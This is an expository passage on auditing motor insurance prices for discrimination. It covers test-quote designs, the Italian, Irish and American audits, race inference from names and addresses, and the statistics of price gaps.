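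The reviewer should next examine validation, the insurer's evidence that the model predicts claims. This means asking for results on policies held back from the fitting, broken down by kind of customer, and checking that the version tested is the version in use. The reviewer should also check whether the people who validated the model were independent of those who built it. Imsirovic suggested looking at what an insurer did when monitoring found a problem, since a dashboard that never leads to change is weak evidence. He also said that two companies can have the same policy and govern their models very differently. When he asks about governance, the most common answer is that a human is involved, mostly in conversation and with little documentation. A better answer would be an example of someone overruling the model.

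A validation report can't show how the insurer chose which results to include. A supervisor with the underlying claims data can repeat the calculation and run fairness tests to detect proxies for protected characteristics. Insurers rarely attempt these tests when they have no data on those characteristics.

The reviewer can then run test profiles through a working copy of the model supplied by the insurer. Unlike someone collecting quotes from a website, the reviewer can set inputs that don't appear on the form, such as a credit score, and can read the pure premium before the insurer adds the loading. Suppose two profiles differ only in postcode and get quotes of 500 and 600. If the working copy shows a pure premium of 400 for both, the whole difference must be in the loading, and the reviewer can switch off the demand model to see whether the difference disappears. A written description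 of the model would not be enough to establish this, because the code may differ from the description. For a tree ensemble, the reviewer can also run many thousands of profiles to look for odd results, such as a price that falls after another claim.

A working copy may still differ from the live system, so the reviewer also has to compare the model's output with the prices customers paid. The reviewer draws a random sample of policies, retrieves the inputs the insurer recorded at the time, and recalculates each price. The young city driver's pure premium was 772.20, so with a standard loading of 25 per cent the price should be 965.25. If the insurer charged 1,040, the extra 74.75 might come from an undisclosed adjustment, a broker's commission, an older version of the model or a mistake. The reviewer can't tell which from one policy, but might be able to from a pattern across many. If most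 of the discrepancies concern customers who have stayed for ten years, for instance, the reviewer should look for a rule that depends on tenure.

The sample of policies has to be large enough to include rare problems. If the insurer misprices 1 per cent of policies, a random sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. With 300 policies, the chance falls to 5 per cent. Governance documents cannot replace checking the prices customers were charged, because they describe what the insurer intends to charge.

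Even if every price in a sample of policies matched what the insurer's model calculates, the reviewer would still need claims data to judge whether those prices follow cost. The sample also leaves out applicants who never became customers, so the reviewer should ask for a sample of refused applications and abandoned quotes too.

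## Collecting quotes for an outside audit

An outside auditor usually lacks a supervisor's access to the model and has only the public quote form on the insurer's site or a comparison website. The auditor can still learn a good deal by sending many requests and changing the answers systematically. The hard part is arranging the requests so that only one attribute can explain a difference between two prices.

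### Paired profiles and factorial designs

*Paired profiles* are two quote requests that are identical except for one attribute. Suppose a driver born in Milan gets a quote of 500, which rises to 584 when the auditor changes the birthplace to Ghana. If nothing else changed between the two requests, the change of birthplace added 84 to the quote.

One pair covers only one kind of driver. Because rating factors can interact, the surcharge might be 84 for a 32-year-old in Milan and nothing for a 25-year-old in Naples. An auditor can check for such differences with a *factorial design*, which includes every combination of the chosen values. With two birthplaces, two ages and two cities, the eight combinations contain four birthplace pairs, four age pairs and four city pairs, so every quote counts towards three comparisons. But each added attribute with two values doubles the number of requests,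 so seven more would raise it from 8 to 1,024.

Fabris and colleagues used a factorial design for their 2021 audit of Italian motor insurance. They requested quotes for compulsory liability cover from a popular comparison website and varied seven attributes:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Gender | Female, male |
| Birthplace | Milan, Rome, Naples, Romania, Ghana, Laos |
| Age | 18, 25, 32 |
| City of residence | Milan, Rome, Naples |
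| Car | New Fiat Panda with a small petrol engine, 2008 Fiat Bravo with a large diesel engine |
| Distance per year | 10,000 km, 30,000 km |
| Claims class | 1 (for over a year), 4, 9, 14, 18, no record |

The claims class summarises a driver's record on a scale from 1 (best) to 18 (worst). It improves by one step after a year without an at-fault accident and otherwise worsens by two. The seven attributes make 2,592 combinations. Italian 18-year-olds may not drive cars as powerful as the Bravo, so the researchers left out those 432 combinations, leaving 2,160 profiles. The other answers were the same in every profile. The driver was employed, single and childless, and nobody else drove the car.

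An audit cannot vary some attributes independently. An 18-year-old cannot have 14 years of driving experience, so the quotes paired the three ages with 0, 7 and 14 years. A price gap between two ages therefore combines the effects of age and experience, and collecting more quotes with the same design would not separate them.

### Random order and repeated requests

Prices can change between two requests for reasons that have nothing to do with the driver. Suppose an auditor collects all the quotes for Milan-born drivers on Monday and for Ghana-born drivers on Tuesday, and an insurer raises every price by 3 per cent overnight. A price of 500 becomes 515, and the auditor would wrongly attribute the extra 15 to birthplace. Prices may also depend on how long a visitor has spent on the site, or on experiments run by the insurer or the website.

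The Italian audit dealt with this by keeping the most important comparisons close together in time and putting everything else in random order:

1. List the 180 possible combinations of age, city, car, distance and claims class, and shuffle the list.
2. For each combination, send a *block* of 12 requests, one for every combination of gender and birthplace. Send them in random order, normally in one browsing session.
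3. At the end of the block, repeat its first request exactly.

Both members of a birthplace or gender pair come from the same block, so day-to-day price changes rarely affect the comparison. If prices rise during a session, the random order stops the rise from falling mainly on one birthplace. Shuffling the blocks similarly protects comparisons of age, city and car, which can span different days. The collection took 17 days in July 2020, with fewer than 200 requests a day to avoid disrupting the website. It produced 19,608 quotes from nine companies, about nine per request.

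The repeated requests measure *noise*, the price differences that appear even for the same driver. Because of a design mistake, the researchers made these requests only in the last 71 of the 180 blocks. The blocks were in random order, so those 71 should cover a fair mix of drivers. But they all come from the end of the collection period, roughly the last week if the pace was steady, so the noise in earlier prices is unknown.

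The noise they did measure was small. The average of the five cheapest quotes agreed to within €5 in 89 per cent of the identical pairs, and the single cheapest quote in 93 per cent. The two requests in an identical pair came at opposite ends of a block, further apart in time than those in most of the pairs that differed in birthplace or gender, so if anything the measured noise should overstate the noise in those pairs.

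Quotes can be noisy, changing even when the customer's details do not. This is easy to overlook because a pricing formula should always give the same answer to the same inputs, as Huang and Hooker assume in their fairness tests. Firth and Martin (2017) found a few exceptions in *CMA Digital Comparison Tools (DCT) Mystery Shopping and Websweep Research Report*, written for Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). They had people enter the same details on a comparison website more than once on the same day. In motor insurance, the top-ranked quote changed in 3 of 39 cases. When the testers tried again after deleting their cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor, the top quote differed from the original in five cases, including one that rose from £367.03 to £401.83. The testers always made the attempt without cookies last. Randomising the order would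 have helped here too, because the results cannot show whether deleting the cookies affected the quotes or prices had simply changed in the meantime.

### Birthplace and gender in the Italian quotes

Fabris and colleagues averaged the five cheapest quotes for each profile, then compared the two averages in each pair. The table shows how much higher the first profile's average was.

| Comparison | Median difference | Middle 90% of differences | Pairs within €5 |
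|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome, not Milan | €7 | –€202 to €240 | 5% |
| Born in Naples, not Milan | €53 | –€50 to €331 | 6% |
| Born in Romania, not Milan | €39 | –€86 to €225 | 9% |
| Born in Ghana, not Milan | €84 | –€48 to €521 | 5% |
| Born in Laos, not Milan | €78 | –€60 to €437 | 6% |
| Female, not male | €0 | –€173 to €187 | 39% |
| Identical requests | €0 | –€6 to €11 | 89% |

People born outside Milan mostly got higher quotes, despite the Italian supervisor's guidance against using country of birth. A *sign test*, which checks whether differences in one direction are more common than chance would explain, gave clear results for all five birthplaces but not for gender.

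But gender can affect individual prices even when the median difference is zero, so an auditor who reports only the median can miss the effect. If 30 women in 100 pairs paid €100 more than the matching man, 30 paid €100 less and 40 paid the same, the median and the average would both be zero, even though gender changed the price in 60 pairs. Something similar happened in the Italian quotes. The average of the five cheapest quotes differed by more than €5 in 61 per cent of gender pairs, compared with 11 per cent of identical requests, so noise at the measured rate accounts for only a small part of the gender differences.

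The surcharge for drivers born in Laos is hard to explain with claims data. Only 69 Laotian citizens lived in Italy, so most insurers would have had at most a few dozen of them as customers, far too few to estimate how their risk differs from that of other drivers. Four of the nine companies did not appear to use gender or birthplace, which makes it harder to argue that an insurer needs them.

### Recording who does not quote

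Each request returned between 5 and 12 quotes, and which companies quoted varied with the driver's profile. One company quoted for none of the 432 profiles aged 18 but for all 1,728 others. A second never quoted for drivers in claims class 18 and almost always quoted for everyone else. A third quoted for every profile in Milan or Rome but for only 26 per cent of those in Naples. On average, profiles aged 18 received 7.1 quotes and those aged 32 received 9.8.

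Technical faults can also make a quote disappear. In 2014, the Italian supervisor tried seven driver profiles on six comparison websites and noticed that riskier drivers seemed to get fewer quotes. Some of the websites blamed timeouts, which the supervisor could not confirm or rule out. Timeouts are unlikely to explain the clearest patterns in the larger audit, because they would not remove one company from every 18-year-old's results and from nobody else's. In 17 per cent of the audit's pairs of identical requests, the number of quotes differed by one, so the average difference from noise was 0.17 quotes, compared with a gap of 2.7 between the youngest and oldest drivers.

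When a company gives a driver no quote, it may have decided not to sell to that driver's group through the comparison website. A missing quote does not prove that the company refuses to insure the driver, since Italian law obliges insurers to offer liability cover to everyone, but the customer still has one fewer offer to choose from. In 26 per cent of the pairs that matched an 18-year-old with an otherwise identical 32-year-old, the company with the cheapest offer for the older driver was absent from the younger one's results.

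Missing quotes can also look like price differences. Suppose a man's five cheapest quotes are 500, 520, 540, 560 and 580, an average of 540. The matching woman gets the same offers except the first, so her five cheapest are 520, 540, 560, 580 and 640. Her average is 568, although no company quoted her a higher price than him. This seems to have happened often where the gap was largest. Among the 5 per cent of gender pairs in which the woman's cheapest quote exceeded the man's by the most, the company with his cheapest quote was missing from her results 84 per cent of the time.

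An auditor needs to record every insurer that did not quote, along with any error message, and try again later to find out whether a fault or a rule prevented the quote. To show that a particular insurer prices by gender, the auditor has to compare that insurer's quotes for the same product instead of relying on averages.

### Checking the insurer's own website

A comparison website could change prices itself. To check, Fabris and colleagues chose one product from one company and repeated part of the experiment on that company's own website in December 2020. They used only 32-year-olds in the two best claims classes, the most typical customers in their design, for a total of 288 profiles and 24 repeated requests.

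| Median difference for this product | Comparison website, July 2020 | Company's website, December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome, not Milan | €23 | €16 |
| Born in Naples, not Milan | €143 | €144 |
| Born in Romania, not Milan | €6 | €0 |
| Born in Ghana, not Milan | €243 | €213 |
| Born in Laos, not Milan | €243 | €213 |
| Female, not male | €0 | €0 |

The pattern was nearly the same on both sites, so the company's pricing must account for most of it. The two collections were five months apart, so they cannot be used to measure any small fee or discount that the comparison website may have added. Comparing one product also removes the problem of missing companies, and about a fifth of the gender pairs on the company's site still differed by more than €5.

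The medians for Ghana and Laos are identical, so the company may have grouped the two countries instead of estimating each one's risk from claims. Its website asked foreign-born drivers when they had arrived in Italy. The test driver had arrived in 2004, two years before getting a licence, so the surcharge was probably not a stand-in for learning to drive abroad.

In the British study, Firth and Martin made a similar check by clicking through from comparison websites to insurers. The motor insurance price differed in only 3 of 126 cases, and in one of those the comparison website had quoted for the wrong type of cover.

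Saved copies of each page are useful if an insurer later disputes a price. The Workplace Relations Commission's *Adjudication Officer Decision* concerns an Irish discrimination complaint about quotes for holders of different driving licences. The insurer denied quoting the customer a 64 per cent difference in June 2020, but confirmed one of 25 per cent.

### The Italian audit repeated in 2024

Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, repeated the audit over two weeks in January 2024. Some members of the original team took part. They used the same website, which is identified as Facile.it in *Auditing online software for bias* (Regragui, 2024), the master's thesis behind the new study. They again randomised the order within and between blocks and included repeated requests.

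The team added marital status, education and employment, for a total of 7,680 profiles. The website blocked automated requests, even from changing internet addresses, so the team had to enter some requests by hand and therefore had to drop some of the original values. They left out 18-year-olds, residents of Rome and two of the claims categories. They also replaced Romania, Ghana and Laos with Morocco and China, because Moroccans are the largest African community in Italy and Chinese people the largest Asian one.

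| Five cheapest quotes | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 2,160 | 7,680 |
| Companies | 9 | 6 |
| Identical requests within €5 | 89% | 98% |
| Median surcharge, born in Rome | €7 | €2 |
| Median surcharge, born in Naples | €53 | €113 |
| Median surcharge, born abroad | Romania €39, Laos €78, Ghana €84 | China €128, Morocco €252 |
| Median difference, female minus male | €0 | €0 |
| Gender pairs within €5 | 39% | 78% |

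The surcharges are again relative to drivers born in Milan. Birthplace clearly still affected quotes more than three years later. It is less clear whether the problem had become worse, because the foreign countries were different, the mix of drivers and companies had changed, and general price levels may have changed. Even the doubling of the surcharge for Naples comes from a different set of profiles. The paper's text gives €200 as the average surcharge for Morocco, but its tables give €371 for Morocco and €200 for China.

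The website now returned only five or six quotes per request on average, so the "five cheapest" were often nearly all of them. One missing product could therefore change their average a good deal, which matters for the new attributes. On that average, drivers without qualifications paid a median of €99 more than those with a master's degree, and widowed drivers paid a median of €35 more than married ones. On the single cheapest quote, both medians were zero. Rondina and colleagues suggest that education may stand in for age, but both drivers in each pair were the same age, and the insurers asked for age directly, so they would have had little need for a substitute.

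A sign test on the five cheapest quotes found a significant gender difference, even though the median difference was zero. With 3,840 gender pairs, the test can detect a slight imbalance that matters little to customers. The average difference was only €4.

The pattern of missing quotes had changed more than the prices had. One company quoted almost exclusively for drivers in the worst claims class, and another quoted only for such drivers in Milan. A third quoted less often for drivers born in Morocco. The 2020 finding that riskier drivers get fewer quotes therefore doesn't hold for every company, and some may specialise in customers that others avoid.

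### The Irish audit

CeADAR (Ireland's AI centre) and the company Idiro Analytics collected nearly 40,000 motor quotes from ten insurers. Byrne describes the method in *Pricing risk*. A separate program filled in each insurer's form for drivers aged 25, 40 and 60 at 20 locations, which differed in house prices, crime, deprivation and ethnic mix. The Irish forms, unlike the Italian ones, had no field for birthplace, so the researchers tested for ethnic discrimination by changing the driver's name.

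Byrne then used regressions to predict the average quote for each kind of driver, adjusting for age, gender, location, insurer, and the hour, day and month of the request. The time adjustments can remove the effect of a general rise in prices during the project, but adjustments shared by all insurers would not account for a price change by only one. Every driver had also started driving at 18 and taken out a policy at 19, so the audit could not separate age from experience any better than the Italian one.

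The audit found no significant difference in quotes between men and women, or between drivers with traditionally Irish names and others. Byrne concludes that the EU's ban on pricing by gender is working well in Ireland. The Italian results are a reason for caution, because an average difference of zero can hide individual differences in both directions. A test of names is also weak evidence of what ethnic groups pay on average, because the groups may live in different places. Quotes were higher in areas with more deprivation, crime and ethnic diversity.

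Location also changed the effect of other attributes. Irish Tech News' *Never mind penalty points where you live is key* gives these examples:

| Change to the driver | Location | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets penalty points | Dublin 17 | €792 | €1,642 | 107% |
| Gets penalty points | Mallow, County Cork | €560 | €941 | 68% |
| Works in retail | Balbriggan, County Dublin | €555 | €747 | 35% |
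| Works in retail | Glenageary, County Dublin | €512 | €540 | 5% |

If insurers used a simple table of relativities, penalty points would raise the price by the same percentage everywhere. The different percentages suggest that, for some insurers, the effect of penalty points depends on location, unless different companies quoted in the two places. An auditor who tested penalty points in only one town could not have detected this.

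### What test quotes leave out

A factorial design produces some unusual drivers. An 18-year-old in Italy can take over a good claims class from a relative in the same household, but would have no reason to take over a bad one such as class 18. Classes worse than 4 are rare among Italian policyholders, yet two-thirds of the 2020 profiles had a worse class or no record. Prices for rare profiles can still show that an insurer uses birthplace. But the €84 median gives rare and common profiles equal weight, so it is not what the typical Ghana-born driver in Italy overpays. Estimating that would require weighting each profile by the number of drivers who fit it.

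Websites may prohibit automated requests or false answers in their terms of use, and Regragui warns researchers to take these terms and copyright law into account. Spacing out requests reduces the load on the site, but the requests may still be prohibited.

Inventing customers also raises ethical concerns. An insurer may pay for a data search on each request, and thousands of quotes that never lead to a sale could distort the records behind its demand model. Nobody buys a policy, however, so no insurer takes on a risk under false pretences. The researchers can also reply that they have few other ways to find unlawful pricing, and that a few thousand requests are a tiny share of a large website's traffic.

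The British study avoided the problem by having testers give their own details. According to GfK's *CMA Digital Comparison Tools (DCT) Mystery Shopping Research* (2017), 124 testers shopped for products including insurance, flights and broadband, following scenarios that fitted their circumstances and stopping before they bought anything. Of 644 attempts, 478 were usable. But honest answers make paired profiles almost impossible, because each tester has only one birthplace and one age.

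Real testers have an advantage over invented drivers when insurers use purchased data. If an insurer looks up a credit-based score and applies a relativity of 1 when it finds no record, two invented drivers would both get 1. The comparison between them stays fair, but it doesn't measure how the score affects real customers. The comparison can mislead if changing an answer also changes the search result. For example, a new name might match a stranger's poor credit record, and the auditor would wrongly attribute the higher price to the name. Using several names for each group reduces that risk. Changing the address also changes everything the insurer knows about the building and the area, so comparing two addresses measures the combined effect.

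Some of this data may concern shopping habits. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2015 Consumer Reports investigation of American insurers that used personal data to predict who would compare prices. An auditor who collects quotes from a comparison website may never see the prices meant for people who don't compare, because everyone requesting quotes there is comparing prices.

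Test requests also return only new-customer prices. Ireland's central bank found that people who had stayed longest with their car or home insurer were paying the most, according to Global Reinsurance's *Customers with the longest tenures are paying the most for insurance*. New-customer quotes could not have revealed this. Since 2022, Irish insurers have not been allowed to charge customers more at a second or later renewal than at an equivalent first renewal, as gov.ie's *Minister Carroll MacNeill welcomes the Central Bank's Review of Differential Pricing Regulations* explains. An outside auditor with only test quotes has neither of these renewal prices. The British rule compares renewal prices with new-customer prices, and test quotes can supply the latter.

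To see renewal prices, an auditor has to get documents from real customers or their insurers. Australia's financial regulator, ASIC (2026), reviewed quotes, renewals and policy documents that five companies had sent to 320 consumers. The companies' eight brands cover about 72 per cent of the country's motor insurance market. But real customers differ in many ways at once, so a gap between two renewal prices is much harder to trace to a single attribute.

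## Measuring price gaps between groups from quotes

An auditor can change the birthplace on an Italian quote form and compare the two prices. British and American insurers don't ask drivers for their race, so an auditor can't do the same with race. Researchers studying whether an ethnic group pays more usually compare prices across neighbourhoods or infer each person's race from their name and address.

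The neighbourhood method uses quotes for one standard driver in many postcodes. The auditor compares prices in areas where most residents belong to ethnic minorities with prices in mostly white areas, ideally ones with similar claims costs. This measures the difference in price between areas, which affects all residents, whatever their ethnicity. Suppose two postcodes with equal populations have prices of 500 and 400, and minorities make up 80 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second. The gap between the areas is 100, but the average minority resident pays 480 and the average white resident 420, a gap of only 60.

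### Inferring race from a name and address

Regulators and lenders in the United States often use *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames with figures on where each group lives. For a person with surname *s* in area *g*, the probability of belonging to group *r* is:

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / Σ P(*r*′ | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*′), summed over all groups *r*′

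Suppose that 60 per cent of people with a certain surname are white and 40 per cent are Black, leaving out other groups. If a zip code has 0.05 per cent of the white population and 0.01 per cent of the Black population, someone there with this surname has a 12 per cent chance of being Black. In a zip code with 0.01 per cent of the white population and 0.09 per cent of the Black population, the chance is 86 per cent. If the auditor assigns everyone to their most probable group, the same person would be classified as white in the first zip code and Black in the second.

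A newer version, BIFSG, adds the first name. Colorado's draft test for life insurers relies on BIFSG when an insurer doesn't know its customers' race. Both versions assume that, within each racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. This assumption fails when relatives share a surname and live near each other.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) tests how the errors affect a measured price gap, using North Carolina's voter register, which records voters' self-reported race. The paper assigns each of 1.85 million voters the average car insurance price for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same zip code. Black voters' average price was $2.66 a month higher than white voters'.

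They then replaced reported race with the most probable group under BIFSG. Of the 379,681 voters labelled Black, 74 per cent were Black and 22 per cent were white. About 11 per cent of those labelled white were Black. If these errors had no connection with price within each racial group, they would shrink the gap:

- The voters labelled Black would pay $2.08 more than the true white average, because many are white.
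- The voters labelled white would pay $0.37 more than the true white average, because some belong to other groups.
- The measured gap would be the difference, $1.71.

But using inferred race, Xin and colleagues measured a gap of $3.42, twice that figure and well above the true one. The method is more likely to label people Black in mostly Black areas and white in mostly white areas, so the inferred label follows the neighbourhood more closely than actual race does, and insurers price by neighbourhood. Adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment reduced both gaps, but the gap was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with actual race ($1.74).

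Studies of mortgages have mostly found that inferred race exaggerates gaps, but a study of loan approvals found that it hid part of them. US authorities used inferred race in a 2013 case in which they ordered the lender Ally to pay $80 million over discriminatory car-loan prices. Republican staff of a congressional committee later dismissed the method as "junk science".

Kallus and co-authors showed in 2022 that names and addresses generally don't *identify* the gap, meaning the data are consistent with more than one value. An auditor can still calculate the range of possible gaps. Alternatively, a trusted third party can hold people's reported ethnicity and run the comparison, so that insurers never see the ethnicity data.

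### The 2017 study of four American states

The best-known neighbourhood comparison in car insurance is a 2017 investigation by ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and Consumer Reports. They asked every state for claims data by zip code, and only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied any. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* describes the method:

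1. Buy quotes from Quadrant, a company that supplies insurance prices by zip code. The main analysis used one driver, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry about 13,000 miles a year.
2. Divide all insurers' liability payouts in each zip code by the number of insured cars there. This gives the *average loss*.
3. For each insurer, fit one smooth curve of price against average loss for minority zip codes and another for the rest.
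4. Average each curve's predictions over the riskier zip codes, those with average losses above $200 in Illinois and $250 elsewhere, and divide the minority figure by the other.

In Illinois and Missouri, a zip code counted as minority if more than 50 per cent of its residents were non-white. In Texas, the share had to be more than 66 per cent. California's definition also required below-median income and many uninsured drivers, so readers can't separate ethnicity from poverty in the state's results.

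| State | Insurers | More than 10% dearer in minority zip codes |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 34 | 33 |
| Missouri | 25 | 21 |
| Texas | 18 | 9 |
| California | 21 | 8 |

The gap appeared at every level of risk in Illinois, but only in the riskiest areas in the other three states. ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* illustrates the Illinois gap with two parts of Chicago. Insurers paid out $172 per car each year in mostly minority East Garfield Park and $216 in mostly white Lake View. Yet Geico Casualty quoted the standard driver $409 in East Garfield Park and $338 in Lake View.

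Much of the Illinois gap comes from how insurers price Chicago relative to the rest of the state. A 1972 law requires each insurer to charge one territorial rate for bodily injury cover throughout the city, and many charge high prices there whatever the local risk. When ProPublica compared only zip codes within Chicago, the number of insurers with gaps above 10 per cent fell from 33 to eight. Farmers Automobile charged 110 per cent more in minority zip codes across the state, but only 5 per cent more within the city.

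In California, the insurers with the largest price gaps had told the regulator that they grouped sparsely populated zip codes together, which state rules allow. These rural areas tend to be whiter, and the insurers gave some of them a lower risk estimate than the state's data supported. A price gap can therefore arise when residents of white areas pay too little, as well as when residents of minority areas pay too much.

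### The dispute over average losses

James Lynch, chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, made the main objection in *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017). He argued that the study compared the losses of all the drivers in a zip code with the price for one hypothetical driver. In his example, people who drive a lot cost $200 to insure and people who drive little cost $100, wherever they live. Everyone in one zip code drives a lot, and everyone in a mostly minority zip code drives little. An insurer that charges someone who drives a lot $200 in both places is pricing correctly. But that price equals the average loss in the first zip code and is double the average loss in the mostly minority one, so it looks like discrimination.

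Comparing areas with similar average losses, as the study did, doesn't remove the problem. If people in one area drive less but have the same claims, each mile there is riskier, and a teacher who drives 13,000 miles a year would cost more to insure there.

Policy limits can have a similar effect. The teacher's policy covers injuries up to $300,000 per accident. If many residents of poorer areas buy only the legal minimum, their insurers pay less after a serious crash, and the average loss understates what the teacher would cost to insure. California's figures include only losses up to the minimum cover, so they avoid this problem, but the other three states' figures do not. The bias could also run the other way if an area has many young or accident-prone drivers, because its average loss would overstate the teacher's cost and the study would understate any overcharging there.

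ProPublica and Consumer Reports replied in Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017) that they had repeated the analysis for more than 40 driver profiles with consistent results. This shows that the results weren't specific to the teacher's profile, but it doesn't answer Lynch's objection, because each profile still compares the same driver across areas, while the losses come from the people who live in each area.

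Lynch also objected, as did California's insurance department, that an insurer's own losses can differ from the state average. ProPublica could check this for one company, Nationwide, which had disclosed its losses by zip code in a 2015 California filing. Using these losses instead of the state's figures raised the measured gap at Nationwide's subsidiary Allied from 14 to 21 per cent. However, the correlation between Nationwide's losses and the state's was only 0.43, so the state average is a rough guide to what any one insurer pays. ProPublica argued that such differences were unlikely to produce higher prices in minority areas at so many companies. That is a reasonable reply to the objection about individual insurers, but differences in mileage or policy limits could affect all companies in the same direction.

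The two organisations asked insurers to release their losses by zip code. Lynch had told ProPublica that publishing such data would mean giving away something valuable.

### Earlier American studies

Previous studies had reached conflicting conclusions, partly because each lacked some of the necessary data. A 1997 Texas study by the consumer advocate Birny Birnbaum found that standard insurers disproportionately rejected drivers in poor and minority areas, who then had to buy more expensive policies. Birnbaum had used a records request to obtain individual insurers' premiums and losses by zip code. The insurers sued, arguing that the data were a trade secret, and a judge ruled in their favour, finding that they would suffer irreparable harm without a temporary injunction.

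In 1998, a national study for state regulators found higher premiums in areas with more minority residents, even after allowing for some risk factors. The study lacked data on losses by zip code, so it couldn't establish whether risk explained the difference. Robert Klein, who worked on the study, told ProPublica that the industry had opposed collecting this data and that the regulators' committee had sided with it.

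In 1998, researchers at the University of South Carolina found no evidence of racial discrimination in Missouri. They had losses by zip code but combined the data from all insurers, so they could have missed overcharging by some companies. A 2007 study of Los Angeles looked at companies separately and found that prices varied with the racial and economic make-up of an area after allowing for risk.

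### Ethnicity and motor premiums in Britain

In Britain, the charity Citizens Advice reported in 2022 that among 18,000 people who came to it for help with debt, people of colour said they spent £250 a year more on car insurance than white people. The difference remained after controlling for sex, age and income, but the charity had no data on claims.

The charity also collected test quotes, making 649 requests with six invented customers in eight English postcodes, according to The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*. Quotes were at least £280 higher where most residents were from ethnic minorities. Usave reported that changing the name to one associated with a particular ethnic group had little effect. Citizens Advice said that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not explain the gap. But eight postcodes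 are too few to separate the effects of four risk factors reliably, and the charity again had no data on claims costs.

In December 2025, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues at the Financial Conduct Authority published *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, an analysis of 6.1 million policies from 2019 to early 2024. Their data included each policy's price and the insurer's own estimate of its expected claims cost. They matched the policies to census data on areas of 1,000 to 3,000 residents. Their regression compared the prices of policies with the same expected claims cost, while also allowing for age, firm, type of policy and whether the area was urban.

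| Place | Residents from ethnic minorities | Average premium | Unexplained difference from an all-white area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bristol | 22% | £515 | £14 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

Before these adjustments, the difference for Luton was almost £300. The remaining £28 might come from operating costs, a margin for uncertain estimates, or something the regulator's data didn't include.

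This is much stronger evidence than test quotes can provide, but it mostly concerns the loading, because the regression treats each insurer's expected claims cost as correct. If a risk model uses postcode as a proxy for ethnicity, the effect is already in that estimate, and adjusting for expected cost removes it from the measured gap. In the earlier example with two postcodes, the model predicted costs of 340 and 460 only because of who lived in each. An insurer that charged exactly those amounts would have no unexplained difference.

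Comparing the estimates with actual claims could reveal such a problem. Barakov and colleagues found that actual and expected costs both rose with an area's minority share, which supports the estimates. But actual claims costs were missing or zero for 53 per cent of policies, and they couldn't always tell a policy without a claim from one with an incomplete record. When they left out the zeros, actual costs rose faster than expected costs as the minority share rose. They therefore couldn't repeat the main regression with actual claims.

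### Standard errors when prices follow a formula

Huang and Hooker reanalysed ProPublica's Illinois quotes to show how an auditor should test prices statistically. Their data cover 34 insurers in 923 zip codes, of which 104 have mostly non-white residents. The standard driver's average price was $482 in these zip codes and $356 in the others, or 35 per cent higher, while the average loss was 12 per cent higher. For each insurer, they fitted this regression:

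ln(*P*) = *μ* + *βA* + *γ* ln(*L*) + *ψC* + *r*

*P* is the quoted price and *L* is the average loss. *A* equals 1 for majority-minority zip codes, and *C* equals 1 for zip codes in Chicago. The coefficient *β* measures the price gap after adjusting for average loss and location in Chicago, and *r* is the difference between the quoted price and the price predicted by the regression.

Regression software also reports a *standard error* for *β*, which estimates how much *β* would typically vary between samples. The usual formula assumes that *r* is random noise with the same spread everywhere. That may be reasonable for claims, because chance partly determines who crashes. But a pricing formula returns the same price every time it gets the same inputs, so here *r* is whatever the auditor's simple regression leaves out, such as the insurer's territories. These omissions may matter more in minority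 zip codes than elsewhere, so the spread of *r* may differ between them.

A comparison of two averages shows what can go wrong. Suppose there are 100 minority zip codes in which *r* has a standard deviation of 0.2, and 800 others in which it is 0.1. The usual formula pools the two spreads and gives a standard error of 0.012. A *robust* standard error uses each group's own spread:

√(0.2²/100 + 0.1²/800) = 0.020

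If the standard deviation in the minority zip codes were 0.05 instead, the usual formula would give 0.010 and the robust one 0.006. The usual figure can therefore be too small or too large.

Huang and Hooker use HC3, a robust formula that also gives extra weight to the errors in zip codes with unusual characteristics. Across the 34 insurers, the robust standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones. All 34 had a statistically significant gap under either formula.

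Both formulas treat the zip codes as a random sample of a larger population. An auditor with quotes for every zip code in a state would know the gap for that driver exactly, with no sampling error to estimate.

### Testing whether a coefficient shifts

Huang and Hooker also use the proxy test from Colorado's draft, which checks whether a factor's coefficient changes when the regression includes race (here, *A*). They apply it to average loss, the only suitable variable in the public data.

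To judge whether a shift is larger than chance would explain, the auditor needs its standard error. The usual method treats the two coefficients as independent and adds their variances. But both come from the same prices, so they rise and fall together from sample to sample, and their difference varies far less than either one. The correct formula subtracts twice their covariance:

Var(*a* – *b*) = Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) – 2 Cov(*a*, *b*)

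If each coefficient had a standard error of 0.0173 and their correlation were 0.993, the usual method would give a standard error of 0.0245 for the difference between them, and the correct formula would give about 0.0020. These values are close to those for Metropolitan Property and Casualty, whose shift was 1.3 standard errors under the usual method and 15.7 under the correct formula.

The usual method detected no significant shift at any insurer, while the corrected one detected a significant shift at all 34. Huang and Hooker flag an insurer only if the coefficient also changes by more than 10 per cent, which leaves 16. Their paper gives the number as 17 in two places, but its list of companies and full results support 16. They chose the 10 per cent threshold by judgement, and a 12 per cent threshold would leave only six.

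The flags don't provide separate evidence of a proxy, because the shift is the price gap on a smaller scale. In a linear regression, the shift always equals the price gap, *β*, multiplied by a number that depends only on how average loss and being in Chicago relate to minority population. That number is about 0.093 for all 34 insurers because they quoted in the same zip codes.

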